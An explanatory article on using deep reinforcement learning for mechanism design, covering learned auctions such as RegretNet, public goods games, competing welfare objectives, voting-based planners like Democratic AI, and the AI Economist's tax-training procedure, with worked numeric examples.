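# Learning Economic and Social Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning

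## The problem of setting rules for people who respond to them

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for people who will respond to them in their own interest. A government faces this problem when it writes a tax schedule, as does a seller planning an auction. A planner (a person, an institution or, lately, a computer program) first sets the rules. People then decide what to do, and the outcome determines whether the planner has succeeded. The rules are the mechanism, which turns what people do or report into payments, taxes or allocations. Leonid Hurwicz started the theory, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed it. The three shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics for this work.

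Over roughly the past decade, researchers have begun to give the planner's task to neural networks, which find good rules by trial and error, usually in a simulated economy or game. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, review this work on auctions, income taxes and the sharing of common funds, and judge it largely at the proof-of-concept stage. The difficulty is the same one economists have always faced, and two small examples with made-up numbers illustrate it.

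### Hidden values and the second-price auction

A seller has one painting and two bidders, Ana and Ben. The painting is worth 80 coins to Ana, and only she knows this. Economists call this private information. The seller cannot give the painting to whoever values it most without asking the bidders what it is worth to them, and Ana will give whatever answer suits her.

Ana's best bid depends on the rule. If the seller fixes the price at 30 in advance and gives the painting to the higher bidder, her best bid is an absurdly high number. If the winner pays her own bid, Ana gains nothing by winning with an honest bid of 80, which is what the painting is worth to her, so she bids less. A bid of 65 would leave her 15 coins better off if Ben bids 60, but if Ben bids 70, he gets the painting even though she may well value it more than he does.

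In a second-price auction the higher bidder wins and pays the *other* bidder's bid. Ana's gain is then 80 minus Ben's bid if she wins, and zero if she loses:

| Ana's bid | Ben bids 60 | Ben bids 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 |
| 80 (honest) | wins, pays 60, gains 20 | loses, gains 0 |
| 100 | wins, pays 60, gains 20 | wins, pays 90, loses 10 |

No bid beats the honest one in either column. Ana's bid determines only whether she wins, since the price she pays is Ben's bid. She wants to win exactly when that price is below 80, and bidding 80 ensures that she does, whatever Ben bids. Economists call a mechanism with this property dominant-strategy incentive compatible, or truthful. The same reasoning holds for Ben, so the painting goes to the person who values it more.

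A seller who cares about revenue may still be unhappy, because the painting sold for 60 when Ana would have paid 79. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The plain second-price auction then brings in 1/3 on average, the expected value of the lower bid. Myerson's 1981 solution for a single item adds a minimum price of 1/2 in this case. With probability 1/4, both bidders are above the minimum and the winner pays 2/3 on average. With probability 1/2, only one is, and that bidder pays 1/2. Average revenue rises to 5/12, about 0.417, but a quarter of the time nobody gets the painting. Honest bidding is optimal under both rules, so the choice between them depends only on what the planner wants.

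### Social dilemmas and free riding

Social dilemmas are another obstacle, besides hidden values. In a social dilemma, each person gains by not contributing, but everyone loses if nobody contributes. Such dilemmas can arise even when everyone has full information.

The standard laboratory version is the public goods game. Four players start with 10 coins each, which they can keep or put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four. Each contributed coin therefore gives every player 0.4 coins, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them.

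If all four players contribute everything, the pool grows from 40 coins to 64 and each player ends with 16. If nobody contributes, each ends with 10. But if one player keeps her coins while the other three contribute everything, she ends with 22 (her own 10 plus a quarter of 48) and they each end with 12. Whatever the others do, a player earns 6 coins more by keeping everything than by contributing everything, so economists expect players to keep their coins, which they call free riding. Real players are somewhat more generous at first, but Tacchetti and colleagues describe how they quickly learn that they earn more by giving little, and the pool tends to collapse over repeated rounds.

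The planner can change this by dividing the pool differently. Suppose it returns a fraction θ of the pool to players in proportion to their contributions and splits the rest equally. A player then gets back 1.6θ + 0.4(1 − θ) = 0.4 + 1.2θ coins for each coin contributed. When θ exceeds one half, this is more than one coin, so selfish players contribute everything and the group's total rises from 40 to 64 coins.

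### The general problem

Written generally, the planner chooses policy parameters θ (tax rates, say, or the sharing fraction just described) to maximise some measure of welfare W, knowing that people will do the best they can for themselves under θ:

$$\max_{\theta}\; W\big(\theta, s^*(\theta)\big) \quad \text{where, for every person } i,\quad s_i^*(\theta) \text{ maximises } U_i\big(s_i,\, s_{-i}^*(\theta);\, \theta\big)$$

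$s_i$ is person *i*'s strategy, or what she does in each situation, $U_i$ is how well she fares, and $s_{-i}$ is everybody else's strategies. Where people hold private information, W and U are averages over what they might know. The condition on the right requires each person's strategy to be a best response to the policy and to the others' strategies. Strategies that satisfy it for everyone at once form a Nash equilibrium. The same policy may have several equilibria, some much better for the group than others.

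The formula has one maximisation inside another, so the planner must work out how everyone would behave under each candidate policy before scoring it. Economics alone does not settle what W should be, because that is a question of values.

Exact solutions are rare. Myerson solved the problem of selling one item more than forty years ago, but the case of two bidders and two items remains only partly solved. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a project in which a simulated government learns to set income taxes, reports that models of optimal income tax in economies that unfold over time have given concrete results only for two periods. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that some goals are impossible to meet. It applies to schemes, such as voting rules, that pick one outcome from people's reported preferences. If there are at least three possible outcomes and no single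 person dictates the choice, then for some preferences somebody does better by lying.

Brute force is of limited use because the problem grows quickly. Suppose two bidders compete for three items, and each item can have only five possible values. Each bidder then has 5³ = 125 possible sets of values, so there are 15,625 pairs. For each pair, a computer must choose six allocation probabilities and two payments, or 125,000 unknowns in all. Each bidder could also tell 124 different lies for each pair, and none may leave the bidder better off than telling the truth. This adds about 3.9 million conditions. With a fourth item, there are nearly 490 million conditions.

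### Why past data mislead

A planner who cannot solve the problem on paper cannot always rely on a model fitted to past behavior to predict what a new policy would do. In the public goods game, players keep their coins under equal sharing. A model fitted to records of that behavior would predict a total of 40 at every value of θ and miss the jump to 64.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas made the general case against the large forecasting models of his day, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. Economists using those models estimated relationships between variables such as income, spending and prices from past data, then simulated alternative policies as if the relationships were fixed. But the relationships summarise people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect, so Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter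 the structure of econometric models". A model may therefore forecast the next quarter very well if policy doesn't change, and still be useless for comparing policies.

One of his examples is a temporary surcharge on income tax. Imagine a household that takes home 100 coins a month and spends 90. A model fitted to this behavior assumes that the household spends 90% of its take-home income, so it predicts that a surcharge of 10 coins will cut spending to 81. But a household that knows the surcharge will end soon would mostly cut its saving instead, and spend perhaps 89. The policy under study has then raised the share that the model assumed was fixed from 90% to about 99%.

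Lucas's remedy was to estimate how behaviour varies with policy. He thought this might be possible where governments change policy through openly discussed and well-understood rules, but he had little hope for it where they act unpredictably. Simulation with learning agents offers an alternative, since the agents learn how to respond to each new policy. Zheng and colleagues claim that their framework therefore "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". That is fair within the simulation but too strong as a claim about the real world, because somebody still has to specify what people want and what they are able to do, and if that specification is wrong, the simulated responses will be wrong too. Tacchetti and colleagues likewise caution that such results are only as good as the model's plausibility and its fit to data.

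### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as a player's coins and what the others gave last round, and passes them through layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. When the network is used to choose among actions, a final step turns its scores into probabilities, and the computer picks an action at random according to these probabilities. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction (the gradient) that most improves some measure of performance.

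In reinforcement learning (RL) that measure is reward. The network observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and observes again, without being told the right action. It is trained to maximise the expected total $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a simulated worker the reward might be the change in her own well-being, and for a simulated planner the change in social welfare. Machine-learning papers call the mapping from observations to actions a "policy", but the game theorist's term, "strategy", avoids confusion with tax policy.

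*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares RL with dynamic programming, the economist's usual tool for decisions over time. Dynamic programming requires the exact probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and it performs calculations for every possible situation. RL learns from samples of experience instead, so it can work wherever building a simulator is easier than solving a complete set of equations.

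Many of the systems in this field use a *policy gradient* method. The computer lets the network act, adds up the reward G that followed each action, and compares it with V, a running estimate of what the network could have expected in that situation. It then makes actions that did better than expected more probable, and the others less so:

$$\text{gradient} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid o_t)\,\big(G_t - V(o_t)\big)\Big]$$

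where $\pi_w(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that a network with weights *w* gives to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$.

The public goods game is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a player's "network" is a single weight *w*, and she contributes all ten coins with probability *p* = $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At *w* = 0 she contributes half the time. Contributing costs her 6 coins, so the gradient is *p*(1 − *p*) × (−6) = −1.5. With a step size of 0.1, *w* falls to −0.15 and *p* to about 0.46. After many such steps she becomes a free rider, though nobody programmed her to be one. If θ is 0.75, contributing gains her 3 coins instead, and the same procedure raises *p*.

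The formula contains the slope of the network's own probabilities but not the slope of the economy, so the planner's objective need not be smooth or even expressible as an equation. But the planner must explore. If it starts at θ = 0.2 and tries only 0.19 and 0.21, it will find that nothing changes once the players have settled down, and it may never discover what happens above one half. A common remedy is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the network's choices are, so that the network does not settle on one action too early.

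Training is not guaranteed to find the best answer. Rawat warns that RL is sensitive to small differences in settings and starting points, and that it can settle on a poor strategy without any sign of a problem. A better tax may exist even when a trained planner fails to beat a simple one. Simulated workers who have not learned to respond well can also make a bad tax look good.

### From automated mechanism design to learned auctions

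The idea of letting a computer design the mechanism predates deep learning. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed treating design as an optimisation problem to be solved separately for each setting. The computer receives the number of participants, their possible preferences and the probability of each, and returns the best of the mechanisms that nobody can gain by manipulating. Because this mechanism only has to work for the preferences that can occur in its setting, it may escape impossibility results that cover all conceivable preferences.

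The revelation principle justifies restricting the search to truthful mechanisms. Any mechanism in which people act strategically can be given an interface that asks for their true preferences and then plays the best strategy for them. Nobody has a reason to lie to the interface, and the outcome is the same as under the original mechanism.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that in settings without payments, finding the best mechanism that involves no chance is NP-complete even for two participants, which means that no known algorithm stays manageable as the problem grows. If the mechanism may use lotteries, linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, solves the problem. But the linear program needs entries for every combination of possible preferences, and as counted above, the number of combinations explodes when several items are on sale. *A Grey-Box Approach to Automated Mechanism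 Design* (2010) describes an incremental approach that starts from an existing mechanism and alters its parts instead of searching the whole space of mechanisms.

Economists have also built agent-based models, which simulate people or firms that follow prescribed rules of behaviour. These models do not require solvable equations and can include people who are not fully rational. However, a researcher usually has to write the rules of behaviour by hand and decide in advance which few features of the policy can vary. Researchers can relax both restrictions by using agents that learn.

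Deep learning entered the field through auctions. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, introduced RegretNet, which replaces the rules of an auction with two neural networks. Both take in the bids. One puts out the probability that each bidder gets each item, and the other puts out what each bidder pays, as a fraction of the value she reported for what she receives, so that an honest bidder never pays more than her allocation is worth to her. Training maximises the seller's expected revenue on condition that every bidder's expected *regret* is zero. Regret is the most that a bidder could have gained by lying, given the others' bids:

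$$\text{regret}_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{v_i'}\, u_i(v_i;\, v_i', v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i;\, v_i, v_{-i})\Big]$$

with $v_i$ the bidder's true values, $v_i'$ a possible lie, $v_{-i}$ the others' values and $u_i$ her gain. If Ana bids honestly in an auction where the winner pays her own bid, and Ben bids 60, her regret is nearly 20. In the second-price auction it is always zero. During training the computer searches for each bidder's most profitable lie, in 25 small steps, and then adjusts the networks to raise revenue and make such lies less profitable, with a penalty on regret that grows for as long as regret persists.

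RegretNet's results were good. For one bidder and two items, with values between 0 and 1, the best truthful auction earns 0.550. RegretNet earned 0.554 with regret below 0.001, and it can exceed the optimum only because it is very slightly untruthful. For two bidders and two items, nobody knows the optimum. Selling the items separately by Myerson's rule would earn 0.833 (2 × 5/12). The best auction from earlier automated searches earned 0.862, and RegretNet earned 0.878. For two bidders and three items, RegretNet took about 9 hours and the linear program took 69 hours. The linear program's computed revenue was higher, 1.53 against 1.291, but it used a coarse grid of values, left a regret of 0.019 and sometimes charged bidders more than their items were worth to them.

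RegretNet does not guarantee that its auctions are truthful. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) points out that some regret remains, and that the only way to measure it is to search for lies, which might miss the best one. Exact checks have since become possible for small auctions. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) still uses RegretNet as a baseline and reports that all its RegretNet auctions were verified as truthful, though such checks took 21 to 100 minutes for one set of ten auctions.

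RegretNet also avoids the hardest part of the planner's problem, which is finding $s^*(\theta)$. If honesty is each bidder's best response, the planner already knows that everyone will report the truth. Dütting and colleagues could therefore draw true values at random and use them as bids, without computing an equilibrium or training simulated bidders. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in the first version of *The AI Economist*, make the same observation about learned auctions in general. The shortcut fails when the same bidders meet repeatedly, because they can then base their bids on earlier auctions. Tacchetti and colleagues cite simulations in which RL bidders came to collude, more often when winners paid their own bids than in second-price auctions.

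The approach used for auctions also fails for income taxes and common pools, where people do not report values to an auctioneer. They work, trade, contribute or hold back, and each person's best choice depends on the policy and on what everyone else does. The revelation principle offers little practical help, because a mechanism that acted on people's reports would have to work out everyone's best strategy, which is the computation the planner was trying to avoid. So researchers who train planners for these problems have had to simulate the people who respond. The AI Economist uses simulated workers who learn by RL. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) trains a planner to share out a common fund in a way that most players prefer, and its simulated players are networks that imitate recorded human choices.

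## What the planner is told to maximise

Training needs a number to increase, and somebody has to choose that number before training starts. In the general problem it was W, the measure of welfare. Most planners in this field have maximised one of four things: total income, a product of equality and productivity, a weighted sum of people's well-being, or votes. An invented example shows how far these can disagree. Four people, Rosa and three neighbours, could live under any of three policies, and these are the incomes they would have after adjusting to each:

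| Policy | Rosa | Each neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 18 | 12 | 54 |
| C | 1 | 13 | 40 |

### Four formulas for incomes and well-being

The simplest objective is total income, $W = \sum_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is person *i*'s income. Koster and colleagues report a version of it called "surplus", which is everything the players end up with divided by everything they received as endowments. In the public goods game described earlier, the surplus is 1.6 if everyone contributes everything and 1 if nobody contributes.

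A planner that maximises the total chooses A. The usual defence is that a bigger total could make everyone better off. Under A, Rosa could give each neighbour 4 coins and keep 28, and all four would have more than under B or C. But the formula does not require her to give anything, and a tax that forced her to might change how hard she works, which the total of 70 coins depends on. Maximising the total also takes a position on who should get what, as *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out about maximising an unweighted average.

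For the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues wanted a measure that would fall if either equality or output suffered. They cite research that links wide inequality to lost opportunities and poor health, while high taxes discourage work. So they multiplied the two:

$$W = \Big(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,G\Big)\times\sum_i x_i, \qquad G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2N\sum_i x_i}$$

The first factor is equality and the second is productivity. G is the Gini coefficient, which adds up the income gaps between all pairs of people and compares them with total income. Its maximum among N people is (N − 1)/N, reached when one person has all the income, so the scaling makes equality run from 0 to 1. For four people the scaling factor is 4/3. Under B, G is 1/12, equality is 8/9 and W is 48. W is 40 under A and 28 under C, so this planner chooses B.

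The product looks like an even compromise, but multiplying it out gives a different impression:

$$W = \sum_i x_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|$$

With four people, this amounts to counting the poorest person's coins twice, the next person's 4/3 times, the next 2/3 times, and the richest person's not at all. If Rosa's income under A rose from 40 to 400, W would still be 40. For any number of people, the weights fall in equal steps from 2 to 0. The top earner's work therefore raises W only through what it brings the others, through taxes or trade. The measure remains in use, for example in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), which uses it to measure overall welfare in the same simulated economy.

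The AI Economist's other objective replaces income with utility, a number for how well off a person is once her work counts against her income:

$$u_i=\frac{x_i^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L_i, \qquad W=\sum_i \omega_i u_i, \quad \omega_i \propto \frac{1}{x_i}$$

$L_i$ is the labour she has done, and η controls how quickly an extra coin loses its value as she gets richer. The weights $\omega_i$ add up to one and favour people with low incomes. (Zheng and colleagues describe the weights both as inverse pre-tax income and as the inverse of the coins a person holds. The two differ for anyone who pays or receives a lot through the tax system.)

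*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a simulation in which language models play both workers and planner, has an objective closer to what tax economists use. It divides each worker's utility by that worker's pre-tax income, and the planner maximises the sum. This follows the tradition of James Mirrlees, whose tax model maximises a function of utility. In that model, the best tax rate depends partly on how much people's work responds to tax and on how much society values extra consumption for each person. Karten and colleagues argue that such quantities have meaning only in terms of utility.

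If everyone in the example works equally hard and a coin is worth the same to rich and poor (η = 0), the weighted formula makes W equal to the harmonic mean of the incomes, apart from a constant. This mean is 12.3 for A, 13.1 for B and 3.3 for C, so B again scores highest, but only narrowly ahead of A.

Maximin, the fourth formula, is less common as a training objective but useful for comparison. It sets $W = \min_i x_i$, the income of the worst-off person. It comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. Only the lowest income affects the score, so incomes of 12, 12, 12 and 12 score the same as 12, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000.

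| Objective | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 70 | 54 | 40 | A |
| Equality × productivity | 40 | 48 | 28 | B |
| Inverse-income weights (simplified) | 12.3 | 13.1 | 3.3 | B |
| Income of the worst-off | 10 | 12 | 1 | B |
| Votes, if each person backs her highest income | 1 | 0 | 3 | C |

Similar reversals occurred in the AI Economist's simulations. Zheng and colleagues compared a stylised version of the US federal income tax with the Saez tax, a schedule calculated from the income distribution and people's sensitivity to tax using a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez tax always did better on weighted utility, but the federal schedule often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. So a claim that one tax is better than another means little without a stated objective.

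### One formula with a dial

Several of these objectives belong to a single family. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, work with the generalised *p*-mean:

$$f(x,p)=\Big(\frac1N\sum_i x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

At *p* = 1 this is the average, which ranks policies the same way as the total. Lowering *p* gives more weight to the poor. The measure becomes the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare, as *p* approaches 0, the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and the income of the worst-off person as *p* goes to minus infinity.

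In the four-person example, A has the highest score from *p* = 1 down to about −0.43, B has the highest score below that, and C never does. Under Nash welfare, A still scores higher than B, by 14.1 to 13.3. Nobody has strong intuitions about whether *p* should be −0.4 or −0.5, yet Rosa's income depends on that choice. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in *p* can lead to very different policies, and note that most earlier work assumes a value.

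They propose giving decision-makers a short menu, or portfolio, of policies. For every *p* from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy on the menu must achieve at least a fraction α of the best possible score for that *p*. The algorithm finds the best policy for a very low *p*, searches for how far *p* can rise before that policy might fall short, trains another policy at that value, and repeats the process until *p* reaches 1. In one illustration, health programme staff must decide which beneficiaries to contact on a limited budget. With α = 0.60, the algorithm produced three policies that favoured different age and education groups.

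Offering a menu is more honest than giving a single answer, but somebody still has to choose from it, and it can hide a conflict if the tolerance is loose. At α = 0.60, the menu in the example could contain only A or only B, because B's total is 77% of A's and A's worst-off person gets 83% of what she would get under B.

### Votes as the objective

In Democratic AI, Koster and colleagues trained their planner to win players' votes, to try to avoid writing a formula for fairness. The mechanism it learned won majorities against several hand-designed ones. They argue that AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative of the wider population, and so should not decide what a fair distribution is. Societies already settle disagreements about fairness by voting, and a planner can learn from votes without people first agreeing on a theory of justice.

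Training still requires a formula, in this case one that predicts votes. In pilot experiments, the best predictor of a player's vote was her payout relative to her endowment. The probability that player *i* votes for mechanism M over a rival M′ is therefore

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s\,(R_i^{M}-R_i^{M'})}}, \qquad R_i=\sum_t \frac{y_{i,t}}{e_i}$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is her payout from the fund in round *t*, $e_i$ is her endowment and *s* is 1.4. The planner maximises the sum of these probabilities over the four players, averaged over many simulated games.

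Dividing by the endowment makes an extra coin count five times as much for a player who starts with 2 coins as for one who starts with 10. This weighting resembles the inverse-income weights above, but it comes from how people voted. The objective also depends on the rival mechanism, because each vote chooses one mechanism over another.

The objective can favour the biggest total or the majority, depending on *s* and the length of the game. Suppose that Rosa and her neighbours all have endowments of 10 and that the incomes in the example are their payouts. After one round, A beats both other policies, with 2.25 expected votes out of 4 against B and 2.19 against C. After ten rounds, C beats both, with 2.41 votes against B and 2.96 against A. When the sums are small, the neighbours barely care which policy they get and vote almost at random, so Rosa's strong preference decides the result. As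 the sums grow, the neighbours vote more reliably for their own gain, while Rosa still has only one vote. In Koster and colleagues' game, however, a wide range of values of *s* led to similar mechanisms.

### Majorities, samples and stated preferences

Policy C illustrates the standard objection to choosing policies by majority vote. Under C, Rosa has 17 fewer coins than under B and each neighbour has one more, yet C wins by three votes to one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, the "tyranny of the majority", but argue that it is less acute in their setting because their endowments follow plausible income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. This is a fair point about redistribution from rich to poor, but it doesn't cover a minority that is also poor.

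A minority has some natural protection if the majority needs its contributions, because it can withhold them. In the same project, a planner trained on purely self-interested simulated players learned to pay mainly the poorer majority. When real people played under this planner, the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost out. People who have nothing to withhold lack this protection.

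Koster and colleagues suggest, more generally, adding protections to the objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. A rule that no policy may leave anyone with fewer than 10 coins excludes C, and B then beats A by three votes to one. But someone has to choose the minimum, which reintroduces a value judgement that the vote was meant to avoid.

Another possible reply is to use a different voting rule. Tacchetti and colleagues mention the Borda count, in which voters rank the options and each option earns points for its position. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, C wins again with 6 points, ahead of B with 4 and A with 2. The rankings don't show that Rosa stands to lose 17 coins and her neighbours only 1. A different rule helps only if it takes account of how much people care, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

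The choice of voters can matter as much as the rule. Koster and colleagues recruited players in the UK and the US through crowdsourcing platforms, and a different public might have voted differently. Tacchetti and colleagues describe two more careful ways to choose voters. Researchers can consult selected stakeholders, as they have done when designing algorithms that match donations to charities and set priorities for kidney transplants. Or they can use sortition, which selects representatives in an unbiased way, as with a jury. Both improve on recruiting through crowdsourcing platforms, though the first requires someone to decide who counts as a stakeholder.

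*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a welfare function to decide whom to ask next for the human feedback used to train AI models. It applies the function to how well the feedback covers each type of person. A planner trained on votes could do the same, so that a small group's preferences would not be modelled poorly just because the group is small.

It is also unclear which preferences should count. As Tacchetti and colleagues note, what people say they want may not match what their behaviour reveals. Koster and colleagues reduced this gap by letting votes affect which mechanism players used next. Players experienced both mechanisms for ten rounds before voting, then played further paid rounds under one of them. Each mechanism's chance of being selected equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. Answers to a survey about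 national taxes have no comparable consequences. Preferences also can't be inferred from earnings alone, because players sometimes prefer a mechanism that earns them less.

Tacchetti and colleagues call training on votes a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They hope language technology may help people reach agreement by talking, which could change their preferences as well as record them.

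### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls proposed a different way to stop people from choosing rules that favour themselves. In his thought experiment, which *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* summarises, people choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own social status, race, gender, wealth or abilities.

Behind the veil, nobody in the example knows whether she will be Rosa. If each place is equally likely, she can expect 17.5 coins under A, 13.5 under B and 10 under C. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that people would maximise the average, which means A. Rawls predicted that they would protect themselves against the worst place, which means B. People would reject C under either prediction, so the veil rules out this kind of exploitation without needing a floor, but it does not settle the argument between A and B.

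Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the two predictions in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, which reports five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant harvested trees on fields of unequal density in a group of four, whose other three members were really computer bots. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would add to the harvest, either helping the worst-placed members or collecting as many trees as possible by helping those on the dense fields. Only some participants knew their own field when they chose.

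In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times higher behind the veil, though with a wide confidence interval (2.7 to 37.6). Two larger studies found smaller ratios, 2.6 and 2.2, the second in a live game where participants steered a figure around the fields. The ratio was 4.5 in a small study where participants knew that the others were bots. In the fifth study, bar charts labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the verbal descriptions, and the veil had no reliable effect. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to put welfare formulas to the public this way, because the result may depend on how the formulas are described.

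Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would stand by their choice, by assigning them to a new field and asking which principle they would want in another round. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off did so again even though it would now put them at a disadvantage, compared with 30% of those who had known their place from the start. The veil did not have this effect on choices to maximise the harvest. When repeating that choice would put them at a disadvantage, 29% of those who had made it behind the veil did so, as did 33% of those who had known their place. However, the extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping to their principle.

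Caution probably doesn't fully explain the main result, although helping the worst-off is a form of insurance. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for 51.2%. But participants wrote these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons.

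The experiments by Weidinger and colleagues support Rawls over Harsanyi only as a choice between those two. They did not offer participants a hybrid principle, which guarantees everyone a minimum and maximises the total above it, although earlier studies found support for such principles. In the four-person example, a minimum of 10 coins leads to A and a minimum of 11 leads to B, so people who agree on the hybrid could still disagree on the policy. At least four of their five studies recruited only UK residents.

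### Voting on the objective itself

People could also vote on the planner's objective and leave the choice of policy to the planner. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Position* and call it Social Environment Design. In each round, participants first report their preferences over a list of welfare functions, such as total utility, Nash welfare and the utility of the worst-off. A voting rule combines these reports into one objective. The planner then sets a policy to maximise it, within a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point. People live under the policy for a while, and the next round begins from the resulting state of the economy.

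Zhang and colleagues contrast this with Democratic AI, where players choose between mechanisms by majority. They suggest that voting on objectives, by a rule that need not be majoritarian, might address the tyranny of the majority. The example gives this some support. With those three functions on the ballot, and utility equal to income, Rosa's neighbours would vote for the function based on the worst-off, and the planner would choose B. They couldn't get C, because no function on the ballot leads to it. But this protection depends on all three functions treating everyone alike. Zhang and colleagues also allow custom functions, and one that counted only the neighbours' incomes would make C possible again.

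The paper illustrates the framework with a game in which players pick apples that never grow back if an area is stripped bare, while a planner taxes and redistributes the harvest. The planner maximises η times the total harvest plus (1 − η) times the smallest, where η is the players' average "selfishness", a trait that the program assigns at random. This is a crude stand-in for a vote, because a selfish player with a poor harvest would want more weight on the smallest harvest, yet her selfishness adds weight to the total. The formula also favours the total because totals are larger numbers than minimums. In the four-person example, A wins whenever η is above 1/9, so equal weights don't produce a compromise. Using the average instead of the total raises that threshold to 1/3.

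Zhang and colleagues released code but no experimental results, so their paper doesn't show whether the process works. They leave open whether people would vote honestly, how to keep the result from overriding minority views, and how to ensure a simulated population represents the real one.

Later work has tried voting on the planner instead. In one version of Karten and colleagues' simulation, workers vote at the end of each tax year to keep the current planner or replace it with a challenger, after both have written platforms to persuade them. Karten and colleagues report that voting raised social welfare further. But they chose the measure of welfare, and the voters were language models playing characters the researchers had described.

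### What the formulas leave out

Any objective that counts only coins leaves out leisure. Suppose that a change to policy B made all four people work twice as long for one extra coin each. Equality times productivity would rise from 48 to 52, although everyone might be worse off. Simulated workers in the AI Economist dislike labour and respond accordingly, but a planner that maximises this product takes no account of their effort. Weighted utility subtracts the burden of that effort and gives extra weight to anyone with a low income, whether she lacks skills or prefers free time.

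None of the formulas includes rights. Maximin adopts only part of Rawls's theory. As *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* sets out, Rawls's first principle gives everyone an equal right to basic liberties, and his second requires fair equality of opportunity and the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. A policy that raised the lowest income by assigning people to jobs against their will would score well on maximin but violate Rawls's principles.

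Some people also judge a tax by something other than the final distribution. In the first version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues mention economists who argue that a person's taxes should match the benefits she receives. A function of final incomes cannot express this view, because it contains no record of who paid for what. The simulation cannot represent it either, because it returns all tax revenue to the workers in equal cash payments and has no schools or roads to pay for.

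Finally, every sum includes only the people in the model. Tacchetti and colleagues note that a mechanism can have side effects on people who never took part in it. A fishing community might vote unanimously for rules that empty a lake within ten years. Total income, equality and votes could all be high over those ten years, but these measures would leave out the people who would have fished there afterwards.

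## Training the planner and the simulated population together

The planner needs a simulated population that has learned to respond to its policies, but the population can only learn from policies it has experienced. Researchers have found several ways around this circularity, which differ mainly in how much the population learns between policy changes.

### One cycle of the AI Economist

In the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues train the planner and the workers at the same time. Their main simulation, Gather-Trade-Build, is a small grid world where four or ten workers collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. The most skilled workers can earn up to 30 coins per house, and the least skilled earn 10. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten equal tax years.

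At every step, a worker observes the 11-by-11 grid of squares around it, its own coins, materials and skill, the market, and the current tax rates. It also sees last year's incomes, sorted and without names. It then chooses one of 50 actions: four moves, 44 trade offers, building a house, and doing nothing.

The planner observes everyone's coins and materials, the market, and what each worker earned last year, but not anyone's skill. It acts only at the start of each tax year, when it picks one of 21 rates for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, or leaves the rate unchanged. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the taxes and divides the revenue equally among the workers.

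A worker's reward at each step is the change in her utility, and the planner's is the change in social welfare. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final level minus the starting level. Apart from discounting, workers therefore maximise their final utility and the planner maximises final social welfare, but both get feedback at every step. The discount factor of 0.998 gives a reward five tax years away about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

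In simplified form, the training procedure of Zheng and colleagues is as follows:

```
PHASE ONE: no taxes; labour costs rise gradually; only workers learn

PHASE TWO: repeat until rewards stop improving
    in each of 30 copies of the economy, for 200 steps:
        every worker observes and acts
        if a tax year is starting: planner observes and sets rates
        if a tax year is ending:   collect taxes, share them equally
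        record each worker's reward (change in her utility)
        record the planner's reward (change in social welfare)
    update the workers' network 40 times from their records
    update the planner's network 4 times from its records
    discard the records
```

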